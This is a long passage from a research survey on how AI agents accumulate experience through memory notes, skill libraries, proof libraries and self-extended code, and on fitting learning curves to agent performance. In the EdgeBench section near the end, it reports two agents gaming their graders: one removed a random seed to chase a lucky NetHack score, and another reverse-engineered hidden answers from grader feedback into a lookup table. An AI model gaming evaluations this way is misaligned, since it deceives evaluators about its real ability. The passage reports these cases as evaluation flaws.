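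Zhang and colleagues' method, ACE, keeps a playbook, which is an itemised list of strategies, facts and common mistakes. It uses three roles, and one model can fill all of them. The Generator attempts the task and marks which entries helped or misled it. The Reflector studies the attempt and draws lessons from it. The Curator turns those lessons into a few new entries, which ordinary code merges into the list. No model rewrites the whole list, so the list can't collapse in one step as the cheatsheet did.

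Each task therefore requires running the Reflector and Curator as well as reading the playbook. The design includes a step that removes duplicates, but *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the released code only adds entries, and that the playbook had to be capped at 100 entries to keep the context from growing too long.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns from failures as well as successes. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt worked and writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. Its prompts tell it to write lessons that apply to other tasks, rather than details of a single website or request. When a new task arrives, the system uses embeddings to find the most similar past task and adds that task's lessons to the agent's instructions.

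### One lesson from start to finish

Suppose bug twelve is a crash in a company's invoice exporter. The agent edits the file that causes it, and the crash stops until the build regenerates that file from a template. The agent then finds and corrects the template and runs the generator, which fixes the crash permanently. If the agent had also upgraded a library along the way, the record wouldn't show which change fixed the crash, so a mistake about the fix can arise before anyone has written a note.

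Next, the system has to judge whether the attempt succeeded. If the agent had stopped after its first edit, the tests would have passed and the system would have stored a bad fix as a success. Ouyang and colleagues' judge, a language model that isn't given the right answer, was correct on 72.7% of tasks on a shopping site. Simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar success rates, so ReasoningBank seems to work about as well even with a fair number of wrong verdicts. Poor feedback did more harm to ACE in a test of labelling financial documents. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when ACE was given the right answers after each document, but fell to 67.3% without them.

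Then the model writes the lesson. A good version is "Files in this folder come from templates, so edit the template and run the generator." If the model shortens it to "Always edit the template", the note will mislead the agent about files that have no template. A note that says only "Fixed the invoice crash" will not be useful.

The agent needs the lesson again at bug thirty-one, where customer addresses lose their accents. The faulty file comes from a template too, but the bug report shares almost no words with the one for the invoice crash, so a similarity search may miss the lesson. Du warns that an agent's immediate input is often a poor search query, and suggests having a model rewrite it first or searching by the agent's current subgoal.

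Retrieving more lessons doesn't solve this. On the shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues measured a success rate of 39.0% with no memory, 49.7% with lessons from one past task and 44.4% with lessons from four. *REM* (2026) tests whether the search or the stored record is at fault, using 99 bugs that are each labeled with the related earlier fix.

Finally, the agent has to apply the lesson. It might ignore the note, or follow it after the team has removed the generator. ReasoningBank instructs the agent to state at each step whether it will use each lesson, which at least shows when it ignores one. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) studies this step in recorded runs of three memory systems on SWE-bench Verified, because two systems can fix similar numbers of bugs while using their memories very differently. Further notes then draw on the new attempt, so following a wrong lesson can produce more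 wrong lessons.

### Success gained and effort saved

A third approach is to test whether notes help before training a model to write them. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this with MemOp, described in *Enhancing Software Engineering Through Closed-Loop Memory Optimization*. A separate memory model reads the record of a finished repair and the previous notes, then writes a new notes file for the agent.

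To train it, the researchers generated 3,200 candidate notes from 100 bugs and ran the agent with them. They accepted a candidate only if it improved at least one of ten measures of success and efficiency and worsened none. They first trained small models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to imitate the accepted notes, then used reinforcement learning to reward notes that improved the agent's results. Unlike ReasoningBank's lessons, these notes deliberately record local details: directory layouts, test commands and project conventions.

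The table shows results for agents that carried experience from one task to the next. The MemOp rows use a trained 7-billion-parameter memory model.

| Study | Test | Agent's model | Success without → with memory (%) | Effort without → with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | AppWorld | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 → 56.1 | Compared with other memory methods |
| Ouyang and colleagues | WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 → 48.8 | 9.7 → 8.3 steps |
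| Ouyang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 → 38.8 | 30.3 → 27.5 steps |
| Ouyang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 → 57.4 | 21.1 → 19.8 steps |
| Guo and colleagues | 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified | Devstral Small | 39.3 → 42.0 | 90.0% → 87.3% of the step limit |
| Guo and colleagues | 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-Coder 30B | 33.8 → 36.8 | 82.0% → 80.7% of the step limit |

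All three studies compare the agent with a stateless twin. Whether the twins had equal budgets is another matter.

On AppWorld, an agent completes everyday tasks by writing code that calls apps such as email. Zhang and colleagues highlight a larger gain of 17.1 points, but that agent began with a playbook built on separate training tasks. The 13.7-point gain in the table is the better measure of learning during use, because that agent started with an empty playbook. ACE took 82% less time to build its playbook than GEPA took to optimise its prompts, and in the financial labelling test it cost 84% less than Dynamic Cheatsheet. These comparisons don't show whether memory is worth the added time and money, because they are not with a bare agent, which has no playbook to build.

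ReasoningBank comes closest to a comparison at equal token use. On the web tasks, the agent with memory took fewer steps and used 3% fewer tokens on acting. But judging attempts and writing lessons used more tokens than this saved, so total tokens per task rose by 4.3%, from about 50,800 to 53,100. Because the agent succeeded more often, tokens per successful task fell by about 13%.

Ouyang and colleagues also gave an agent without memory five attempts at each shopping task and had a model choose the best. It succeeded on 42.2% of tasks, while the agent with memory succeeded on 49.7% with one attempt. This is good evidence that the lessons helped in a way that extra computing did not. The gains on SWE-bench Verified are less certain. With one run of each agent over 500 bugs, the difference between their scores could have a standard deviation of up to about three points from chance alone.

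MemOp's largest gain in success, 5.25 points, comes from a setting in which the agent immediately reuses notes from a single attempt, so it doesn't measure transfer between tasks. Across tasks, the gain was at most 3.0 points, and the agents in the table used only about 2% to 3% fewer steps. Guo and colleagues ran each agent four times on the 100 bugs, but the difference in success still has a standard deviation of up to about 3.5 points. All six combinations of agent and trained memory model improved in the cross-task test, but they share just two baselines, so the six results are not independent.

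The agent's cost also fell, by 12.5% with Devstral and 10.3% with Qwen3-Coder. But the success rates reported with those savings match the single-attempt setting, so the savings don't show that work gets cheaper from one bug to the next. The figures also exclude the cost of training the memory model, which runs on local hardware. Using Claude Sonnet 4 to write the notes instead cost $53.89 per 100 tasks, more than four times the cost of the Devstral agent. Small models without the training were cheap, but their notes lowered the agents' success across tasks by 2.5 to 5.25 points.

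### Changing the weights during use

An agent could also learn by changing its model's weights, and would then have no notes to read. One way to do this is self-distillation, which Idan Shenfeld and colleagues applied to continual learning in 2026. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the task x and a demonstration c of how to do it, while the student sees only the task. The student writes an attempt, and at each token the training compares the probabilities that the two assign to possible next tokens. It then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

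D( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_θ(· | x, c) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The teacher's side stays fixed during each adjustment. After enough of them, the student behaves as if it had seen the demonstration. In the invoice example, the agent would go straight to the template without a note telling it to.

Deployed agents seldom learn this way, for practical reasons. Most companies rent access to a model and can't freely change its weights. If a provider let every customer's agent keep learning, it would have to store and run a separate version of the model for each customer and retest it after updates. Training on new tasks can also damage old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Zhang and colleagues add that changing the context is generally cheaper, and that people can read it and delete an entry that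 is wrong or private. A company can also reuse the notes when it upgrades to a new model, whereas updates to the old model's weights don't carry over.

MemOp is a compromise: it trains the model that writes the notes before deployment and leaves the agent's weights alone.

### When the full history is enough

Keeping the full record in context is a sensible first choice when one agent works through a few dozen related tasks and the record fits comfortably in the window. It needs no extra software and avoids the risk that a summary will omit a detail that matters later. At 10,000 tokens per bug, a million-token window fills up after about a hundred bugs, though cost and waiting time may become a problem well before then.

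Other reasons to switch have little to do with length. If fifty agents work in parallel, each has its own context, and they need a shared store to learn from one another. If the next task depends on one result from weeks ago, finding it may matter more than keeping everything in context. Du cites MemoryArena, a test in which tasks in later sessions depend on earlier ones. Replacing an active memory system with long context alone cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. This is the opposite of the ranking in Continual Learning Bench.

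An agent can keep the full record of its past attempts without carrying all of it in context. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* found that lessons a model kept rewriting helped at first and later did harm, while raw records of past attempts remained competitive. If an agent stores the originals and retrieves only a few of them, its context stays short, and it can still return to the full record of bug twelve if its note about the template turns out to be wrong.

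## Reusing skills, tools and code

An agent with a note about the invoice exporter knows to edit the template and run the generator, but it still has to find the right template, work out the generator's options and check the result each time. It could instead save a script that does these steps, along with a short page on when to run it. A saved procedure like this is called a skill, and a collection of them is a skill library. For language-model agents, the idea goes back to Voyager (2023), which played Minecraft and saved each program that worked to call again later.

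Today a skill is usually a folder containing a text file that describes when to use the skill and what steps to follow. The folder sometimes also contains scripts. Zhong, Lu and colleagues trace the format to Anthropic in *SkillLearnBench* (2026) and note that GitHub, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex have since adopted it.

### From a finished task to a skill

Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Phronix*, describe an agent that had to add tracing software to a genomics program to show researchers how the program reads and writes its files. The agent finished after 50 tool calls and saved nothing. Replaying its commands wouldn't have worked, because some named directories and temporary files that existed only in that session. But the agent had learned one thing worth saving, that the tracer needs an extra linker flag to build on that computer.

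Phronix, a system built to prevent this loss, first logs what the agent tried at each step and whether it worked. It sorts the log by kind of operation, such as running tests, so that an agent installing the tracer in the next project can find the lesson. Then it writes the skill. The linker flag is the same every time, so Phronix puts it in a small program that the agent can call by name. Choosing which functions to trace takes judgment, so Phronix covers that part with written advice.

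Before saving a program to its library, Phronix compiles it, removes file paths that exist on only one machine, and rejects it if the library already holds the same code under another name. These checks show that the program loads, but further tests are needed to show that it does the right thing. When a new task arrives, a search returns short passages from at most five skills, or nothing if none is relevant enough. The agent also needs a way to look up tools, because listing them all takes up context. With about 1,150 tools, the descriptions alone came to some 95,000 tokens in every request.

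On 30 bugs from a standard test set, agents that already had a Phronix library used about 0.4 million tokens per bug, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 million for a single attempt by the plain agent. But the library came from an earlier pass over the same 30 bugs, so this mostly measures recall. The first pass, which began with an empty library, is a better measure of learning. With three different models, it used 4%, 5% and 41% fewer tokens than the plain agent. It also solved far more bugs, but Phronix could make up to five attempts at each bug and the plain agent made only one, so the gain isn't due to the skills alone.

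Finding a skill gets harder as the library grows. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents that had to search a collection of 34,000 skills. They often failed to load a useful skill even when it was in their workspace. When the collection held no skill made for the task, they did little better than agents with no skills. Agents can also load a skill without benefiting from it. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of investment tasks, nearly all the models loaded their self-written skills in 97.7% of runs, but their accuracy rarely improved.

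### Learning three business platforms on the job

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested a skill library under conditions much closer to ordinary use. Their agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, works through a terminal and sends commands directly to a company's software. It handled tasks on ServiceNow (IT support), GitLab (software project hosting) and ERPNext (orders and accounts). A typical task is to order a tablet from the company catalogue. After each task, a program checks whether the software's records have changed as they should.

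The researchers gave the agent a directory where it could keep any notes, procedures or scripts. The agent did each platform's tasks once, in sequence, and kept the directory throughout. The comparison agent did the same tasks but started fresh on each one.

| Platform | Tasks | Cost per task, fresh start → kept directory | Change in cost | Change in success (points) | Skill files written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
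| ServiceNow | 330 | $0.78 → $0.44 | −43.7% | +3.4 | 11 |
| ERPNext | 207 | $0.46 → $0.35 | −23.9% | +5.3 | 25 |
| GitLab | 192 | $0.28 → $0.31 | about +11% | +1.6 | 2 |

The agent wrote its skills while it worked, so these averages include the cost of writing and reading them. Over the whole series, the agent saved about $112 on ServiceNow and $23 on ERPNext, but spent about $6 more on GitLab.

On ServiceNow and ERPNext, the directory grew quickly over the first third of the tasks and then levelled off, once the agent had met most types of task. If the savings followed the same pattern, the agent did most of its learning on ServiceNow in about the first 110 tasks. On GitLab, the agent wrote to the directory only three times. Bechard and colleagues suggest that the model already knew GitLab's well-documented interface from training, so it had little to learn.

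The files' contents support this explanation. The procedure was often a single command, and most of the text around it described pitfalls the agent had discovered by trial and error. In ERPNext, for example, setting so_required to 1 allows invoices without sales orders, the opposite of what the name implies. Files for both less familiar platforms recorded which internal field matched which on-screen label.

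Bechard and colleagues warn that they used one model and one fixed order of tasks, and that a useful skill helps more when the task that produces it comes early. They take the results as evidence that keeping skills helps, "not as calibrated estimates of how much". The gains in success are less certain than the savings. They treat differences of 1.2 to 1.5 points on ServiceNow as comparable to the variation between runs, so the 1.6-point gain on GitLab may well be chance. Most of the tasks were also simple and needed only a few commands on one system. Bugs in a codebase vary more than these tasks, so a skill for fixing one will probably apply to fewer others.

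### Training a model to manage the library

The ServiceNow agent organised its own directory, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CODESKILL*, trained a separate model with 4 billion parameters to manage a coding agent's skill library. The coding agent's own weights stayed fixed. The small model extracts two kinds of skill from records of past attempts. Some cover a whole type of task, such as how to locate and confirm a bug, and others cover an event that can happen in any task, such as a particular error message. The model revises skills when new attempts expose a gap. It then adds each new or revised skill to the library, merges it with an existing one or drops it.

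The training reward for producing a skill is

R = λR_Q + R_A · R_E

R_Q is a language model's rating of the skill, and λ is the weight given to that rating. R_E is the agent's score on a related task with the skill, minus its average score on that task without it. R_A measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the agent followed the skill. Because the formula multiplies R_A by R_E, a skill gets no credit for a success the agent reached while ignoring it.

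Li and colleagues tested the library on setting up Python and Java projects, fixing bugs and solving terminal problems. The average pass rate rose from 29.32% without skills to 40.35% with them, with gains of 10.6 to 11.6 points in each of the four groups. On problems that every method solved, the agent's average step count fell from 44.12 to 35.99. When the same small model managed the library without the training, the pass rate was 29.72%, hardly better than with no library.

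Extracting skills, without revising them, raised the average pass rate to 37.88%, so most of the gain came from simply having skills. Revising them raised it to 39.53%. Merging some skills and dropping others then cut the library from 1,252 skills to 676, and the pass rate still rose slightly.

The agent went through the whole test set twice to build the library before the final test, so these numbers don't describe a learning curve. For each task, the researchers hid any skill that came from that task, but the agent could still use skills from all the others. An agent in real use would have only the skills from tasks it had already done. Li and colleagues leave to future work a test on tasks that arrive in sequence, along with the full cost of building and maintaining the library. The fall in steps therefore shows only how many steps the skills save once they exist.

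### Do agents write skills as well as people do?

Zhong and colleagues designed SkillLearnBench partly to answer this question. It has 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms or finding the earthquake farthest from a plate boundary. Each task comes in several variants, 100 in all. A model writes skills for a task after seeing one variant, and a fixed agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then uses them to attempt every variant. The results below for model-written skills are averages over the six models that wrote them.

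| Source of the skill | Accuracy (%) | Tokens used to solve a variant |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 10.17 | 727,000 |
| Model, single draft | 30.44 | 461,000 |
| Model, revised after its own attempt | 31.08 | 390,000 |
| Model, with advice from a teacher | 27.47 | 528,000 |
| Model, following Anthropic's skill-writing procedure | 27.33 | 406,000 |
| Human | 74.50 | 590,000 |

The best method closed about a third of the gap between no skill and a human-written one. The best single combination, a first draft by Sonnet 4.6, reached 38.83% and closed 45% of the gap. The token counts exclude the tokens used to write the skill, and they make methods that lead quickly to a wrong answer look more efficient than they are.

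The test somewhat favors the human-written skills over the model-written ones. Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent usually failed without help and that an agent had solved at least once with the human-written skill. This excluded tasks on which the human-written skill was useless, but the researchers applied no such filter for the model-written skills.

The models' skills still had weaknesses. At least 98.9% of them contained only written instructions, whereas about a third of the human-written skills included scripts. The models' skills worked as well on new variants of a task as on the one the model had seen, so their main weakness seems to be that they omitted important steps. Some were also too rigid. In the earthquake task, Claude Opus 4.6's skill fixed the column names and map projection in advance, while Sonnet's searched for the right columns. In a four-round test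 on office tasks, accuracy rose after the model first revised its skill without help, then fell sharply with further revisions. Accuracy kept rising when a teacher who had the human-written skill answered the model's questions.

In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills that agents wrote themselves lowered pass rates by 8.1 to 11.5 points in three commercial harnesses compared with using no skills, while human-written skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *SoK* (2026), a survey, cites earlier results from the same benchmark in which self-written skills lowered pass rates by only 1.3 points on average. In both cases the agents wrote their skills before trying the tasks, so the results show what a model can write down from its training and provide little evidence about learning from experience.

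Skills produced by more recent systems outperform human-written ones on average. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), agents scored 74.92% without skills, 81.17% with human ones and 85.24% with their own. *Skill∞* (2026) starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically. With GPT-6 Luna, it scored 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for human skills and 45.5% for no skills. Skills that the agent wrote for itself without testing them lowered the score to 42.9%. Human skills remained well ahead in cybersecurity (68.6% to 51.4%), but the automatically improved ones were ahead in software engineering (65.7% to 47.1%).

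### When a skill pays for itself

A skill pays for itself once

(saving per use) × (uses) > cost of writing + cost of testing + cost of maintenance

In a hypothetical example, a skill costs $12 to write and test and saves $0.34 per run, the average saving on ServiceNow. The skill pays for itself on the 36th run. If the software changes every 20 runs and each repair to the skill costs $2, the saving falls by $0.10 per run, and the agent needs 50 runs to break even. Writing the skill isn't worthwhile if the agent will do this type of task only ten times.

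Measured break-even points vary widely. In MUSE-Autoskill, writing a skill took about 364,000 tokens, and each use saved about 139,000 compared with using a human-written skill, so the savings made up for the tokens spent writing it after roughly three uses. The comparison leaves out the effort of writing the human skill.

*EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found a much less favourable result. Its agents attempt a task, write a skill from the record of the attempt, and then repeat the same task in a clean workspace, which should favour reuse. On a subset of 12 tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, however, runs with the skills used no fewer tokens and cost no less than runs without them, so no amount of reuse could recover the tokens or money spent creating the skills. In waiting time, the skills broke even after 9 uses, or after 14 if the agent had written them before its first attempt.

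Peng and colleagues also ran a control with an empty skill. On four tasks, the agent's score rose by 4.05 points with its own skills and by 19.84 with the empty one. Each figure comes from a single run, so the empty skill's larger gain was probably due to luck. But the result shows that chance, or a change in the instructions around a skill, could easily produce a gain that looks like learning.

The cost of a reusable skill also includes the failed attempts to write it. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a project in which an expensive model writes skills for robots and a cheap one carries them out. The median successful attempt cost $6.69, but the total cost, including attempts that produced nothing usable, was $55 per finished skill.

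Skills that are expensive to write can still save money if they are used enough times. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one set of automatically written skills cut running costs by 22.32%. Writing them cost $37.59, which reduced the saving to 2.70% when spread over the 300 tasks in the test. Spread over 3,000 tasks, the writing cost would be less than 2% of what the tasks cost without the skills. Skills from the software's own developers, which cost the study nothing, were cheaper overall in seven of eight settings.

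Shortening a skill adds little to the saving per use. Xu and Wu (*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, 2026) found that a skill is a small part of what the agent reads, and that the provider's cache already makes most of it cheap. The choice of model affected cost much more. A skill can therefore save more if it lets a cheaper model do the job. *Teaching the Harness* (2026) calculates break-even for that case by comparing a taught model with a stronger one that needs no teaching.

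### A library of proofs

The code an agent leaves behind can also affect its later work. The tests, helper functions and workarounds from forty-nine bug fixes may make the fiftieth bug easier or harder to fix.

Mathematical proofs are well suited to reuse. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, every theorem in a library has passed the checker, so a later proof can use it without repeating the argument. Agents can also make a result easier to reuse. *CircuitProver* (2026), which verifies hardware designs, removes the original circuit's names and incidental assumptions from a finished theorem, then stores the general version with a note on when it applies.

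*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) measured how much effort such a library saves. Agents had built the library from textbooks on numerical methods and related mathematics, and by November 2026 it held 1.7 million lines of Lean. Other entries in the library used 74.9% of the definitions and theorems in the part based on the main textbook. In the test, the same agent proved each of 60 statements from research papers three times with the library and three times without it. All 360 attempts succeeded, so they differed only in effort.

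| Useful results in the library | Statements | Change in time | Change in tokens | Change in length of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | +2.6% | +10.5% | +1.8% |
| One | 20 | −56.8% | −38.8% | −41.7% |
| Two or more | 10 | −61.8% | −56.7% | −59.1% |

Searching a library that held nothing useful took the agent little time, and a single useful theorem cut its time by more than half. The overall saving depends on how often the library has something useful, and the figures exclude the effort of building it.

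Other tests also suggest that the benefit depends on how closely the problems are related. In *ProofEvolve* (2026), the library grew during the test. When researchers designed later problems to build on earlier ones, this growing library let the agent prove 2.7 times as many. On real competition-style theorems, a library of the model's own proofs added only 3.3 to 5.3 percentage points. However, *DreamProver* (2026) cites a re-analysis of LEGO-Prover, an early system of this kind, that found no clear evidence of reuse or better results when the systems compared had the same computing budget.

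### Agents that extend their own code

Ordinary software has no checker that keeps bad code out. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents have to build on their own code. It has 36 problems, split into 196 stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. It then has to add support for two more programming languages, searches by code structure, automatic corrections and finally three more languages. An agent that wrote the first version for Python alone will have to rewrite much of it.

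The agent starts each checkpoint with its earlier code and the new requirements, but without the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests, so the code is all it keeps from earlier checkpoints.

None of the 15 models completed any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. That measure is harsh because the tests for earlier features still apply, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. Counting only the tests for new features, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints. Across all models, the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold from the first to the last, even though the agents were changing a much smaller share of the code by then.

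Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code itself changed. They give each function f a weight

mass(f) = CC(f) · √SLOC(f)

where CC(f) is the number of independent paths through the function, and SLOC(f) is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight that sits in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 12 paths and 100 lines weighs 120, as much as ten functions with 3 paths and 16 lines each. A program made up of these eleven functions has an erosion of 50%.

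Erosion rose in 77% of runs. Agents tended to add each new feature to a function that was already complicated. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240, with nearly identical blocks for seven options. The share of repeated or needlessly wordy code rose in 75.5% of runs.

Average erosion was 0.34 across 473 human-maintained Python projects, compared with 0.68 in the agents' code, and it rose over time in only 53% of the human projects. The agents' code also eroded about five times as fast per step, partly because the agents' steps were larger. Each agent step added a whole new feature, while a step in the human projects was one commit sampled from the project's history.

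Asking for better code helped mainly at the start. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid reduced erosion by 34% to 58% in three OpenAI models, but the code generally kept getting worse at about the same rate. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the run. With this prompt, the share of checkpoints at which the models passed all the tests fell by 2.4 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, already wrote less eroded code than the others, so current models may do better.

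The rising cost is weaker evidence of harm than the erosion figures, because later checkpoints would require more work even from an agent with perfect code. Orlanski and colleagues never replaced an agent's code with a clean version, because they wanted it to build on its own earlier decisions. To measure the effect of those decisions, a tester could give one agent its own code at the fifth checkpoint and an identical agent a well-designed program with the same features, then ask both to add the same new feature.

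## Fitting the curve and reading speed from it

Suppose a tester has timed an agent on its first sixteen bugs and wants to predict how long the sixty-fourth will take. The prediction depends heavily on which curve the tester fits to those sixteen measurements.

### Which curve to draw

A power law in the number of repetitions, the form of Wright's law, never levels off, although each doubling needs twice as many bugs as the one before. An exponential curve approaches a floor instead:

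T(n) = F + (T(1) − F) · e^(−c(n−1))

T(n) is the time the agent takes to fix the nth bug, F is the floor that practice can't lower, and c sets how quickly T(n) approaches F. With each bug, the gap between T(n) and F shrinks by the same fraction. This curve would suit an agent that has a limited number of things to learn about a codebase, and whose test suite takes 25 minutes to run however much the agent knows.

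Over a short series, a power law and an exponential can look almost the same. If an agent needs 60 minutes for its first bug, an 80% power law gives 31 minutes for the eighth and 25 for the sixteenth. An exponential with a floor of 25 minutes and c = 0.26 gives 31 and 26, and the two curves never differ by more than about four minutes over all sixteen bugs. By the sixty-fourth bug, the power law has fallen to 16 minutes while the exponential is still at 25. Real repair times vary by much more than four minutes from one bug to the next, so sixteen of them aren't enough to tell which forecast is right.

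Psychologists have the same disagreement about people. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* cites Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) among those who dispute the power law of practice and report exponential curves for individuals. In most types of experiment, *Refining the Law of Practice* found support for a delayed exponential, in which practice helps little at first and the exponential improvement comes later.

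A curve fitted to scores needs a different shape from one fitted to times because scores usually have a maximum. One candidate is an S-curve in log time, where the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again on an axis with 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours equally spaced. On a linear time axis, the slow start may be too short to see.

### Averages of abrupt curves

Testers usually average over many runs before they fit a curve, and the average can have a shape that no single run has. Suppose six agents each take 60 minutes per bug until they discover that the faulty files come from templates, and 20 minutes on each bug after that. They make the discovery on bugs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 respectively. Their average time falls from 60 minutes on the first bug to 53 on the second, 47 on the fourth and 40 on the eighth, and continues to fall by about seven minutes each time the bug number doubles. Each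 agent improved in a single step, but the average looks like steady learning with diminishing returns.

Averaging may explain part of the psychologists' disagreement. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* cites a 2001 simulation study by R. B. Anderson in which the average of many exponential curves was a power function. The power law could then be a property of groups and a poor guide to any one learner.

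An individual's learning curve can also consist of several power laws joined end to end. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) analysed 25,280 curves, each with 500 measurements, from people practising four cognitive tasks. Joined power laws fitted the curves significantly better than a single one, even after a correction for the extra parameters. Performance typically dropped briefly at a join and then rose above its earlier level, as one might expect when someone replaces a familiar method with a better one. An agent that rewrites its test script halfway through a series might show the same dip, and a tester who stopped the series during the dip would conclude that experience had made the agent worse.

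### EdgeBench

In *EdgeBench* (July 2026), Zhu, Zhou and colleagues at Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, fitted S-shaped curves to about 38,000 hours of agents' work on 134 tasks. The tasks include 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in combinatorial optimisation, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 games. Agents can work on each task for at least 12 hours. Human experts spent a recorded average of 57.2 hours per task, and 320 hours on the longest.

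The agent works in one container, where it can run its own tests and simulations. When it submits a solution, a server copies the files into a second container, runs hidden tests there and returns a score or a diagnosis. The agent can submit repeatedly but must wait between submissions. The server also grades the agent's files at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result, so the researchers can follow its progress between submissions.

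Five models made three 12-hour runs at each task. The table gives their average scores out of 100 at different times.

| Hours | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 29.0 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 36.5 | 30.9 |
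| 12 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

To these averages Zhu and colleagues fitted a log-sigmoid, an S-curve in the logarithm of time:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S(t) is the best score so far after t hours. S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time when it reaches half of S_max, and β sets how sharply it rises around t_mid.

With a ceiling of 54.3, a midpoint of about 50 minutes and a β of 1.06, the formula reproduces Opus 4.8's column to within 0.3 points. Because β is close to 1, each doubling of the time roughly halves the ratio of points still missing to points already gained. That ratio is 0.39 after two hours, 0.19 after four and 0.09 after eight. The agent had already reached 72% of the ceiling after two hours, so the table shows only the upper part of the S-curve.

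R², the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for, was at least 0.997 for all five models. The same formula fitted each of the six groups of tasks, though less closely in the small groups. It also fitted longer runs, with R² of at least 0.993 for four models over 28 hours on 80 tasks and for two models over 72 hours on 18 tasks.

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because a score that can only go up, averaged over 134 tasks, will rise smoothly, and many three-parameter curves can fit a smooth rise. Zhu and colleagues tried three other S-curves, which had typical errors of 0.398, 0.402 and 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. A straight line in log time did much worse, at 0.717. The data support a curve that levels off but hardly favour one such curve over another, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

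Predicting later scores is a harder test of the formula than fitting known ones. Zhu and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 6.5 hours of each model's average and used it to predict the rest of the 12. The typical error stayed below one point for every model. GPT-5.4's scores differed most from the forecast, perhaps because its provider's service failed more often after the sixth hour. But the five models gained only 2.0 to 4.5 points from hour 6 to hour 12, so even a forecast of no further progress would have ended within five points of the actual scores. Predicting hour 12 from the first 30 minutes, before the midpoint, would be a much better test of the formula.

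### Scores that can't fall

The *EdgeBench* curves plot the best score so far. If an agent scores 40, then 25, then 30, the curve stays at 40. This is reasonable when someone will use only the best solution, but it hides every setback and makes a lucky score look like progress.

The researchers saw an extreme case while they were still building the tasks. An agent playing the dungeon game NetHack removed the fixed random seed from its program because more variable results gave it a better chance of one very high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. A best-so-far curve would have made the agent appear to be getting steadily better at NetHack, even though it was relying on chance to produce a high score.

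Another agent learned about the grader instead of the task. It had to predict the flow of fluid past a cylinder, and the grader returned the error on each case. After more than 400 submissions, the agent had worked out the hidden answers from those errors and stored them in a lookup table, which scored a perfect 1.000. The best physics-based solution scored 0.165. The researchers revised or dropped tasks with such flaws before the main tests and limited how much the feedback reveals about the answers.

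For a series of bugs, the tester can easily avoid the trap by plotting the time for every bug, including the slow ones, rather than the fastest time so far.

### Why the curve might have this shape

To explain the log-sigmoid, Zhu and colleagues treat a task's score as a large number of small units, some of which the agent has unlocked. Each unlocked unit makes others easier to reach. A program that runs can be debugged, for example, and a proved lemma helps with the next theorem. Let x be the unlocked share of the attainable score. If unlocked units help locked ones about equally throughout the task, progress is proportional to the share that can help, x, multiplied by the share still to gain, 1 − x:

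dx/du = βx(1 − x)

The variable u measures how far the agent's search has gone into the task. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, fastest when x is one half, and slow again at the end because little remains to be done.

The logarithm comes from an assumption about difficulty. Suppose that each further level of difficulty doubles the amount of searching and that the agent searches at a constant rate. The time it needs then grows exponentially with the level, so the level it has reached grows with the logarithm of time. Replacing u with log t gives

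dx/d log t = βx(1 − x)

and integrating this gives

log(x/(1 − x)) = β log(t/t_mid)

which is the log-sigmoid formula with x = S/S_max.

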